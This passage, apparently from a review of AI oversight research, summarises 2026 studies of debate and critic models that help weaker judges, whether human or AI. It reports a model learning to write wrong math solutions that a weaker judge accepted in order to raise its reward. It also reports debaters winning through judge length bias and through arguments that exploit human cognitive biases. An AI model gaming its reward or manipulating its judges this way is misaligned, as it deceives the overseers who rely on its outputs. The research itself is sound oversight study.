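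Recent experiments support both the hope and the objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested a critic on code and logic puzzles in five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of summarizing them. A single critique provided most of the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the objection, since a critic no better than the judge at spotting errors has little to add.

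Training can make debate more useful. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on math problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When they also trained the model to criticize solutions, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when training used the correct answers.

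The critic's arguments had to be limited to 150 words. Without the limit, they grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favored long arguments. But the limit can keep a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. Mathematics problems also have definite answers, unlike many questions about harm.

People seem to benefit from debate but remain easy to mislead. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent after they read a debate, but did not improve after they questioned a single AI adviser. Even 58 percent is only slightly better than guessing, although about half of the judges, by design, started with a false belief about the topic. Results for AI judges were mixed.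 In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined 196 decisions that human judges had explained, all from debates in which one side's argument exploited a cognitive bias. The judges chose that side 62 percent of the time. Those who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, but no type of reasoning protected judges from the bias.
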